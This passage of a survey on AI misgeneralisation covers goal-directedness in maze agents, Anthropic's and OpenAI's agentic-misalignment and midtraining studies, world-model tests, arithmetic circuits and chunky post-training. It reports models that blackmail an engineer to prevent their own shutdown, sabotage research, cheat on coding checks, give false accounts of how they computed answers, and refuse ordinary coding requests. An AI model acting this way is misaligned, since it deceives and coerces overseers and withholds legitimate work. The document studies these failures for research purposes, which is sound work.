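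When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner, depending partly on the maze. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner forked, the network reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model that used only three distances, such as the distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps, so cheese that was close but behind a wall still attracted the network.

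Mini and colleagues then looked at a layer about halfway through the network. It has 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 channels. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid that corresponds roughly to the map of the maze. They looked at these grids for mazes with the cheese in different places and found 11 channels with high activations at the cheese's location.

To test whether the network used these channels, they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affected the network's choices mainly by carrying information about where the cheese was, though they also carried some other information.

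The researchers could also redirect the network by hand by setting a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5. The network then often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured this control as the geometric mean of the probabilities the network gave to each step on the direct path to the target. In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, this mean was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than either edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it. Targets far from the route to the top right corner were harder to reach.

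In another edit, the researchers recorded the network's activations for a maze with and without cheese, and called the difference, a list of numbers, the cheese vector. Subtracting it made the network much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner drew the network to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the network away.

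These edits rule out the simplest explanation of the failure, that the network never learned to recognise cheese. Several parts of the network tracked the cheese, and it often went there, but other parts of its computation drew it towards the corner. Behavioural tests could show that the network sometimes went to the wrong place, and the internal evidence shows that it had the means to follow the cheese even then. The researchers traced only part of the cheese tracking, so their evidence does not fully explain what determined whether the network went to the cheese or the corner.

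### Goals in a language model agent

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran a similar study on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model. They gave the model a maze as text and told it to reach a goal square one step at a time. A probe trained on the model's activations identified what each square contained, such as a wall or the goal, with up to 75.7% accuracy. The probe usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position.

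Editing this information was much harder than in the maze network. The researchers replaced activations with those from a maze in which the goal or the agent had moved. Replacing them in a single layer, at the positions where the probe had worked, had no effect. The model's moves changed only when the researchers edited all the layers at once, at particular points in the text. So far, the probe shows that the information is available to the model, but not how the model uses it.

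The same study found that the model was drawn to useless keys, much like the agents in the keys and chests game. When a maze contained a key but no door, the model picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of attempts. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Nobody had trained it on these mazes, and its instructions stated the goal, so the association must have come from its earlier training.

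Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how earlier training affects later goals. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Most agents had two stages of training, each with its own target. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

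The agents' choices were mostly consistent, although training had never required them to choose. The researchers gave each object a score for each agent, so that in any pair the agent should choose the higher-scoring object more often. Scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the other pairs.

The first target still influenced an agent after the second stage of training, even when the two targets had nothing in common. If the targets shared a feature, such as their shape, training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new target's other features. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change the agent's final preferences considerably.

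Shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite in a smaller test, in which an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The two studies used different objects and colours, so neither result establishes a general preference. But Brown and Young built a simple model that predicts an agent's choices from its sequence of training stages. The model also worked for kinds of sequence they had not used to fit it.

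### Claude models in agent tests

Chat assistants also go through several training stages, and developers increasingly use them as agents that can send emails or run programs. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) tested models from several companies in simulated workplaces. In one scenario, a model with access to company email learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that the engineer is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer cancelled the shutdown. The people and companies were fictional, and Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real use. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, which summarises its later research, reports that Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

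*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, most of their safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tool use. This had been enough while people mainly used the models for chat. The models' skills carried over to work with tools, but their good behaviour carried over less reliably.

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the bad behaviour. Safety training might have rewarded it by accident. Other training, such as training in coding, might have caused it as a side effect. Or safety training might not have covered enough situations, so that in unfamiliar ones the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. Pretraining text includes many science fiction stories about AIs that turn against people, and the scenario may have resembled the opening of one.

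To compare these explanations, the researchers ran a scaled-down version of post-training, mainly with alignment data, on a smaller, Haiku-class Claude model. The rate of bad behaviour fell slightly, then levelled off early in training. If the safety rewards had encouraged blackmail, the rate should have risen. These results suggest that the behaviour existed before post-training and that the safety data did little to remove it.

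Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This also supports the gap explanation, because one would expect it if safety training had attached good behaviour to the Claude character. The evidence that the misbehaviour was not a side effect of other training is weaker. Alignment kept improving during the researchers' reinforcement learning runs, but those runs used tasks meant to reduce harmful behaviour, not the full mix of coding and other capability training.

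Under this explanation, the Claude case differs somewhat from CoinRun. The CoinRun agent earned full reward for running right throughout its training, but nothing suggests that Claude was ever rewarded for blackmail. Claude's behaviour is closer to that of Brown and Young's agents, whose later training had not removed preferences from an earlier stage.

### Training on actions and on reasons

The obvious remedy was to train on scenarios like those in the test. Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of them and kept only the responses in which the model behaved well. They then tried to improve the responses by adding instructions that encouraged the model to think about its values and explain its reasons openly. They removed these instructions before training the new model. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of bad behaviour across three tests, which covered blackmail, research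 sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

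Every example in the first training set showed a model resisting a temptation very similar to those in the test, yet the rate fell by only seven points. Adding the reasons had a much larger effect. The examples in the last row look quite different from the test, because the person faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one, a security engineer for a power grid wants to let automated defences act without human approval. Claude rewrote each answer in these examples to agree more closely with its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. Without this final step, the rate was 19%.

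When a model trains on scenarios that resemble a test, the test becomes close to in-distribution, so a good score is weaker evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. The models trained this way did better on the three tests but not on a broader automated assessment, where the model trained on advice did best. The released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios like those in the test, and Claude Opus 4.5 had not. Sonnet 4.5 almost never chose blackmail, but it misbehaved more often than Opus 4.5 in unrelated situations.

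The researchers also made ordinary safety training more varied by adding tool descriptions to harmful chat requests and writing more elaborate background instructions, though the model never needed the tools. With this change, the model improved slightly but noticeably faster on the three tests. The change resembles moving the coin in a few CoinRun training levels, except that the new examples still did not require the model to act as an agent.

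Anthropic reports that all its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onward have scored perfectly on the original blackmail test. The result is weak evidence in Haiku 4.5's case, because it too had trained on similar scenarios. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) have since described four other failures of leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

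### Documents about intended behaviour

If the bad behaviour comes from pretraining, developers could try to change what the model learns from documents. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on generated articles about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. None of this text was about blackmail. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% after training on a large set of these documents and then on general chats. In a separate experiment, the models kept this advantage through reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behaviour.

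In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, tested a related idea. A model spec is a document that describes how a model should behave, and midtraining comes between pretraining and post-training. The researchers suspected that examples of good behaviour fail to generalise because the examples fit several principles, just as reaching a coin at the end of the level fits several goals.

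In one experiment, the documents a model had read earlier determined what it learned from later examples. Two copies of Llama 3.1-8B were trained on the same chats, in which an assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Before that, one copy had read documents that attributed such preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other had read documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After the chats, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

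Li and colleagues then used a spec about self-preservation, which includes an explanation of why fear of being shut down can distort a model's judgement. They tested the models on scenarios similar to Anthropic's blackmail test.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, bad behaviour | Qwen3-32B, bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No spec training | 68% | 54% |
| Example chats with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Spec documents, then example chats | 5% | 7% |

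Documents alone did far less than the combination. The advantage over example chats depended on how many chats were used in training. Qwen3-32B came close to zero without any documents when it was trained on up to 80,000 examples that included written reasoning. Li and colleagues therefore caution that the method may add little to very extensive reasoning training.

They also compared specs that shared the same five rules. Adding either an explanation of each rule or more detailed sub-rules reduced bad behaviour. The explanations did more to stop models from reinterpreting a rule to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, such reinterpretation fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with sub-rules.

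### Why OpenAI found little effect

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI behaviour. Extra documents about well-behaved AIs reduced the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%, and part of the effect survived post-training. OpenAI built on this work in March 2026 but obtained much less encouraging results.

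OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a test of the same kind of document on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose a good action, another on the same number about AIs that choose a bad one, and a third on neither set. All three then had reasoning training in subjects such as mathematics and coding.

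On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked as expected, though the differences were small. In most chat tests, the copy trained on examples of good AI behaviour and the one trained on bad examples behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the copy with no extra documents. When the models were tested as agents, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly, and the copy trained on bad examples did better on some individual tests. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made alignment more prominent to the model, but has no firm explanation.

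The experiments differ in several ways that could account for the disagreement.

| | Kutasov and colleagues | Li and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Articles about Claude's constitution, stories about good AIs | Discussions of a spec and its reasons | Fictional scenarios in which an AI chooses a good or bad action |
| Amount (tokens) | Up to about 350 million | 41 million | About 340 million |
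| Later training | General chats, in some runs also safety examples and reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Example chats that follow the spec | Reasoning training with no safety training |
| Main agent tests | Blackmail, sabotage, framing | Scenarios similar to the blackmail test | Covert rule-breaking, cheating on impossible coding tasks |

The amount of text is an unlikely explanation, since Li and colleagues found a large effect with about an eighth as much as OpenAI used. The lack of safety training is a more plausible one. OpenAI left it out to isolate the effect of the documents, so its model had no later examples of good behaviour to learn from. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the documents worked mainly by changing what the model learned from such examples.

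This cannot be the whole explanation, because Kutasov and colleagues found a large effect when only general chats followed the documents. Their documents explained the principles behind Claude's intended behaviour, whereas OpenAI's mostly described what particular AIs had done and why. OpenAI also put its models through more demanding reasoning training, which may have weakened the effect.

Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of tests. OpenAI's chat tests included a version of the blackmail scenario, which was one of only two where the copy trained on good examples clearly differed from the copy trained on bad ones. The copy that had read about good AIs behaved better, in line with Anthropic's results. The impossible coding tasks measure whether a model cheats to pass a check, and Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to prevent a model from learning to cheat when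 its training rewards cheating. A more direct comparison would put a model trained on spec documents through OpenAI's reasoning training, once with example chats and once without.

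## Models that predict well with the wrong internal procedure

A model can also give correct answers by a different procedure from the one its users assume. A navigation app stores a street map and searches it for a route. A language model trained only on written directions is given no map, but it may build an internal equivalent to predict the next turn. Researchers call an internal representation of how a domain works a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models trained on routes through Manhattan had learned the layout of its streets.

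### Taxi routes through Manhattan

The researchers started from records of taxi rides and wrote out routes on a street map with 4,580 intersections. Each training example contained the start, the destination and a list of compass directions such as "north" and "east". One training set contained the shortest routes, a second contained the shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third contained random walks through the streets. They trained transformers on each set to predict the next direction.

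The models did very well by ordinary measures. Given a start and destination that had not been paired in training, they produced a valid route 96% to 99% of the time. The model trained on the shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. A probe could also identify the current intersection from each model's activations in more than 90% of cases.

A model with no map at all can score highly on a test of single steps. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a move is illegal only when its column is full. Similarly, two intersections in Manhattan may allow the same next turn and differ only in the turns possible several blocks later, so the researchers designed two tests that cover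 more than the next step.

The compression test uses two different routes to the same intersection, on trips with the same final destination. The driver is in the same place either way, so the same directions are possible afterwards. The researchers sampled 30 continuations from the model after the first route, then checked whether the model gave every direction in them a probability above 1% after the second. The model failed if any continuation included a direction that did not meet this threshold.

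The distinction test uses two routes that end in different places. It looks for the shortest continuations that are possible from the first place but not from the second. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model accepts after the first route and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the differences the model draws that are real.

| Training routes | Next direction valid | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
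|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with simulated traffic | nearly 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| A perfect map | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The compression test is strict, so a score of 0.10 does not mean that nine in ten directions were wrong. But looking only one step ahead would have missed the problem. The model trained on random walks scored 100% on compression when the researchers compared only the next direction, and 50% when they compared full continuations.

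The researchers also drew the map implied by each model's routes. They kept the real intersections, used real streets wherever they could, and added a false street only when a route could not otherwise continue. The map for the model trained on random walks had streets labelled north-west that initially ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. The researchers picked starts and destinations at random here, which made the task harder for the models, and 20% to 35% of the routes were invalid. But scattered errors would not explain how distorted the map was, because when the researchers added random errors to real routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan.

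Such a map depicts the model's outputs, not something found inside the network. A test with detours shows more clearly why the map matters in practice. At some steps, the researchers replaced the model's direction with another possible one, chosen at random, and let the model continue from there. The table shows the share of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of steps | 10% of steps | 50% of steps | 75% of steps |
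|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, with simulated traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 steps, so with detours at 1% of steps, roughly a third of routes would include at least one. About a third of routes failed, which suggests that the model seldom recovered from even one detour.

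A random walk resembles the trip of a driver who is constantly diverted, so the third model had in effect trained for this test. It had also trained on far more data than the first. But the second model had about 14 times as much data as the first and was no more robust, so the kind of route probably mattered more than the amount of data.

Two models trained on Othello games differed in the same way, though both almost always chose legal moves. The one trained on computer-generated games scored 0.98 on compression, and the one trained on championship games scored 0.00. When the researchers replaced 10% of the moves with other legal ones, the first model still completed 97% of its games legally, while the second completed only 5%.

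Later work suggests that these failures are partly due to network design and training. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained 48-layer networks on the Manhattan data. These were about as large as Vafa and colleagues' smaller networks, which had 12 layers. Adding depth helped substantially, but adding width made little difference. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) trained models to predict several steps at once. This improved the compression score but slightly lowered distinction precision.

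### Orbits without the law of gravitation

Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that also accounts for many other things. The force between a sun of mass m₁ and a planet of mass m₂ at distance r is

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that predicts orbits accurately had learned anything like this law.

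Researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it a little further to output the force on a planet, giving it the true force at 1% of the points on orbits in our own solar system. If the model had already worked with forces, it should have needed few examples, but its estimates were poor.

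A larger test used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. Given the model's force estimates for five samples of solar systems, the program produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which does not include distance. The same program found Newton's law every time when given estimates from a simple predictor that had the true masses, positions and velocities, so the examples contained enough information to recover the law.

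The team also gave a small version of the task to three general language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the models' estimates were poor too, but the team did not tell them in the prompt that the numbers were forces, and newer models may do better.

Vafa and colleagues further trained an Othello model to reconstruct the board from the moves so far. The model often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. Predicting legal moves requires knowing only part of the board, and the model had apparently kept track of little more than that part.

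### Arithmetic from many narrow rules

The tests so far show that a model lacks a coherent map or law, but reveal little about how it computes its answers. Researchers use circuit analysis to investigate this. A circuit is a small set of connected parts of a network that together carry out a task. Circuit analysis is part of mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as studying a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

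Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the circuits that language models use to complete arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =". They studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, which represents each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token. To find the parts that mattered, they used activation patching, which meant swapping in activations from a different problem, much as Mini and colleagues did with mazes.

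When Llama3-8B solves an arithmetic problem, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position in the text, and layers in the second half of the network then produce the answer. This circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance on these problems. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers (1.5% of the layer's neurons) were enough to produce the answer.

Most of these neurons follow a narrow rule. One is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to certain digits, to the remainder after division by some number, or to two equal numbers. Suppose one rule raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another those of numbers that end in 8, and a third those of numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, the correct answer to 226 − 68, fits all three rules.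 Nikankin and colleagues call this collection of rules a bag of heuristics.

An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such rule. The researchers then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. On sums to which the rule applied, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It generally fell less on other sums. The model still got most of the affected sums right, partly because other rules also supported the correct answer.

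In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, more rules applied to the sums the model got wrong, although the researchers had expected mistakes where too few rules applied. For those sums, the rules gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. To predict an error, someone would therefore have to add up the rules' effects on that particular sum.

The researchers chose the categories of rule themselves, so they may have missed patterns that people do not easily recognise. They also note that models reading numbers one digit at a time may work differently, because the written methods taught in school depend on separate digits.

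### Tracing 36 + 59 through Claude

Anthropic's researchers found a similar mixture in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies the model using a method described in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues). The researchers train a replacement model, in which features that are easier to interpret stand in for some of the network's original parts. They then draw a graph of how the features influence each other and the answer.

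When Claude adds 36 and 59, it uses two main paths in parallel. One path estimates the size of the answer by combining features for "about 36" and "about 60" into a feature for a sum near 92. The other works out the last digit by combining features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" into a feature for a sum that ends in 5. Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, and Claude answers 95.

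The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in text with no written sum. For example, it helps Claude predict the year of a journal volume from the volume number. A narrow rule can therefore be useful well beyond the problems where someone first finds it.

When a user asks Claude how it got the answer, it describes a different method from the one it used. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), it describes the standard school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing the sums.

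The mismatch is harmless for 36 + 59 but was more serious in another test. Claude claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, but the researchers found no sign of the calculation. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to produce steps that led there. Failing to find a calculation is weaker evidence than tracing the addition, because the method captures only a fraction of what Claude computes, even on short prompts. A person also needs a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words.

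### Addition on a clock face

Some networks do learn one general procedure. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analysed one such network, a small transformer they had trained to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. This is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 100 + 30 gives 17.

The network represents each number as an angle. For a whole number k, called a frequency, it turns a into the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. It then combines the two numbers with the identities

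cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

The result is the angle of the sum. Passing the top of the clock needs no extra step, because angles repeat after a full turn. The network then scores each possible answer c based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and different wrong answers score high at each. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer that is off by 8 scores about 1.4.

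The network did not learn this procedure at first. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It had memorised these after about 1,400 passes through the data, but it did badly on the other pairs until about 9,400 passes, when its performance on them improved sharply. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the procedure, they could measure its progress separately. One measure kept only the five frequencies in the network's output, and another removed those five and kept everything else. During the long period when the test score barely moved, the answers from the five frequencies alone kept improving. With those frequencies removed, performance on the training pairs got worse, which means the network was coming to rely on the clock procedure even for pairs it had memorised.

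The remains of the memorised answers still spoiled the network's output on new pairs. A penalty on large weights gradually removed these remains during training, and the test score then rose quickly. A developer who watched only the test score would have seen a sudden change, although the internal measures showed a gradual one. But the researchers could design these measures only after working out the procedure in the finished network, which is much easier for a small network with one exact task than for a language model.

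### Predicting errors from the mechanism

Knowing a model's procedure would be most useful if it helped people predict errors on new kinds of input. In *Internal causal mechanisms robustly predict language model out-of-distribution behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does, on tasks that included manipulating symbols, retrieving facts and following instructions. They identified the intermediate results that a model used to reach its answers, then used these to predict whether its answer to a new question would be correct.

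When asked to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude first activates features for Texas as an intermediate result. When Anthropic replaced these with features for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

Huang and colleagues proposed two methods. Counterfactual simulation checks whether the model has computed the intermediate result for a new question. In the Dallas example, it would check whether the model had identified a state in a form that the later steps could use. Value probing uses the value of the intermediate result to predict whether the model's answer is correct. Both methods worked well on questions like those used to develop them. On out-of-distribution questions, they did better than methods that used internal features without considering whether those features affected the answer.

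This is good evidence that a mechanism can help predict errors, at least in tasks simple enough for researchers to identify it. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets out a competition to test whether mechanisms can also help predict errors in olympiad mathematics. Each case consists of a problem, a model that solves it and a type of change to the problem, such as new side lengths for a triangle. Entrants have to predict whether the model will still succeed. The organisers count a model as not robust if it fails on most of the changed versions.

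The organisers planned to use 180 problems, 30 of them hidden for the final test, and at least eight of the best models from an earlier contest. Mathematicians wrote the solutions as short programs, which can generate new versions of a problem and their answers. This lets the organisers test which models are robust.

They tried two simple predictors on one model with 8 billion parameters. A probe on the model's activations reached 58% accuracy, with results varying by about 8 points. A predictor based on the model's confidence while reasoning reached 69%, varying by about 10 points. Guessing would reach 50%, so the probe may be little better than chance. The stronger predictor measures how certain the model is, which reveals little about the procedure it uses. Mishra and colleagues had the same difficulty with their physics problems.

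The competition's rules allow any signal, including statistics that require no access to a model's internals. A high score would therefore show that robustness is predictable, but not necessarily that anyone understands the model's reasoning. The organisers scheduled the final ranking for 1 December 2026.

### When a patchwork of rules is good enough

One could argue that a patchwork of rules does not matter if the answers are right, since people also estimate and use rules of thumb. The Manhattan model trained on random walks supports this argument. It scored only 0.50 on compression but still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half of its directions were replaced.

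Later work on orbits also supports this. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found a fault in how the original orbit model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol, so the model had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring positions, and it had learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues trained new networks on a simplified version of the task, with the coordinates as ordinary numbers and random noise added during training.

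What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they could use. When a network could use two, a probe could read the gravitational force from its activations almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999). When it could use 100, a probe could read the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of 0.998, but the force with only 0.9. This suggests, though probes alone cannot prove it, that the two-position network calculated the force, as Newton did, and the 100-position network fitted an ellipse, as Kepler did. The 100-position network also predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise.

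A patchwork of rules is not good enough when the model will meet situations the rules do not cover. The Manhattan model trained on the shortest routes was nearly perfect on ordinary routes, but that score did not show that it would do badly on detours. Someone who expects detours has to test the model on them or include them in the training data.

A model that predicts well may still work poorly for anything other than its training task. The original orbit model predicted positions very well but was nearly useless for estimating forces. Liu and colleagues suspect that a network that fits ellipses would also fail on motion unlike anything in its training data, though they did not test this.

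Long tasks are another problem, because small errors accumulate. If 99.9% of a model's steps are valid and the errors are independent, about 96% of 40-step routes will have no errors, but only about 37% of 1,000-step routes will.

These risks are smaller when someone can easily check the result. A program can compare a route with a street map before the driver leaves, and a calculator can check a sum. Scientists who hope to discover an unknown law from a model's predictions have no such check, whereas the orbit model's formulas were obviously wrong only because physicists already knew the right one.

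## Chat assistants that apply a learned behaviour in the wrong place

When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 answers that the sum is wrong, then gives 13 as the correct total. It gets the arithmetic right but contradicts a user who is also right, a response that would suit a false claim. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) searched for failures of this kind in leading chat models. They traced some of the failures they found in an open model to its training data.

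Haiku rejected most correct sums of two small numbers, except where the numbers were equal or the first was twice the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rejected many, though less consistently. The researchers then gave Haiku one sum in dozens of wordings, 20 times each. The table shows some of the results.

| Question | Answers that said "no" |
|---|---|
| Is 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Does 2+5 equal 7? | 100% |
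| Is it accurate that 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is two+5=7? | 65% |
| Will 2+5=7? | 20% |
| Is it valid that 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Is it true that 2+5=7? | 0% |
| Is (2+5)=7? | 0% |

Murray and colleagues saw no clear pattern of grammar or formatting in these results. A tester who happened to write "Is it true that 2+5=7?" would have found nothing wrong.

Other failures were more troubling. A user told Claude Opus 4.5 that they had accidentally locked their son in his room and that his friend was crying. The model called this "an amusing little riddle" and offered a solution in which the boy was a donkey. Sonnet 4.5 refused to write an ordinary web function, apparently because the request contained words such as "invoice" and "voucher". Developers want an assistant to correct errors, solve riddles and refuse dangerous requests, but only when appropriate.

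### How separate datasets create the cues

Developers assemble post-training data from many separate datasets, or chunks, each meant to teach a particular behaviour. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open model from the research institute Ai2, lists 19 datasets for supervised fine-tuning, with 939,344 prompts in all. Each dataset also has accidental patterns from the people or programs that wrote it. Murray and colleagues found the following patterns in four of these datasets.

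| Dataset | Prompts | Intended lesson | Accidental pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evol CodeAlpaca | 107,276 | Write code | Requests in very formal language |
| NuminaMath-TIR | 64,312 | Solve mathematics problems | Questions with LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas |
| CoCoNot | 10,983 | Push back when a request rests on a mistake | "When did this person invent that?", always about a false invention |
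| Fixed identity prompts | 240 | Say who made the model | Questions about an AI model's maker, always answered "Ai2" |

Murray and colleagues argue that the model applies each behaviour based on such patterns. They call this chunky post-training. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a causal account of a similar problem. A dataset builder's intention shapes both the task and the manner of the answers, so the two occur together throughout the dataset. Nothing in that dataset alone shows which of them the model was supposed to learn. Another dataset could separate them, but only if it contained one without the other, and the makers of different datasets seldom check for this.

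This differs from a classical shortcut, where the right answer is well defined. A photo of a cow on a beach should still be labelled as a cow, and in language inference a sentence pair has a correct label even if a model finds it by counting words. A model learns from post-training data that it should sometimes contradict a user, but the data seldom specify exactly when. Murray and colleagues therefore had to write their own rules for what counted as a failure. If a user asks whether the Earth is round and the assistant says no, it is an oblate spheroid, their rules for needless contradiction class the answer as a moderate violation. Someone else might call it pedantic but correct. The sum 5+8 is an easier case, because no reasonable rule would have the model reject it.

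### Searching for misplaced behaviour

A developer can't list every odd combination of topic and wording that a user might type. Murray and colleagues built a program called SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures) to search for the ones that make a model respond in unintended ways. It needs only a model's outputs, so it also works on commercial models whose weights and training data are secret.

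SURF builds its prompts from attributes, which are short descriptions such as "the query is in Russian" or "the query asks for a yes or no answer". The researchers had a language model extract these from the prompts in Tülu 3's supervised data. They also wrote a rubric for each kind of failure, stating when the behaviour is and is not appropriate. The search then repeats four steps.

1. SURF draws up to five attributes at random for each new prompt, and a language model writes a prompt that fits all of them. A round typically produces 360 prompts.
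2. The model under test answers each prompt.
3. A judge, also a language model, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it violates the rubric. A score above 70 means a clear failure that a user would find unwarranted.
4. SURF stores the highest-scoring prompts from all rounds so far, and gives the attributes in them more weight in the next draw.

The weight of an attribute a is the sum of the scores of the stored prompts that contain it:

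w(a) = Σⱼ sⱼ · 1[a ∈ Aⱼ]

Here sⱼ is the score of stored prompt j and Aⱼ is its set of attributes. The last factor is 1 if the prompt has the attribute and 0 otherwise. Dividing an attribute's weight by the total weight gives the probability of drawing that attribute.

Suppose SURF is searching for needless contradictions and can store three prompts. The first is a yes-or-no question about arithmetic and scores 90. The second is a yes-or-no question about history and scores 60. The third is an arithmetic question in Russian and scores 30. In the next round, a new yes-or-no question about history scores 80 and replaces the third prompt.

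| Attribute | Weight before | Probability before | Weight after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
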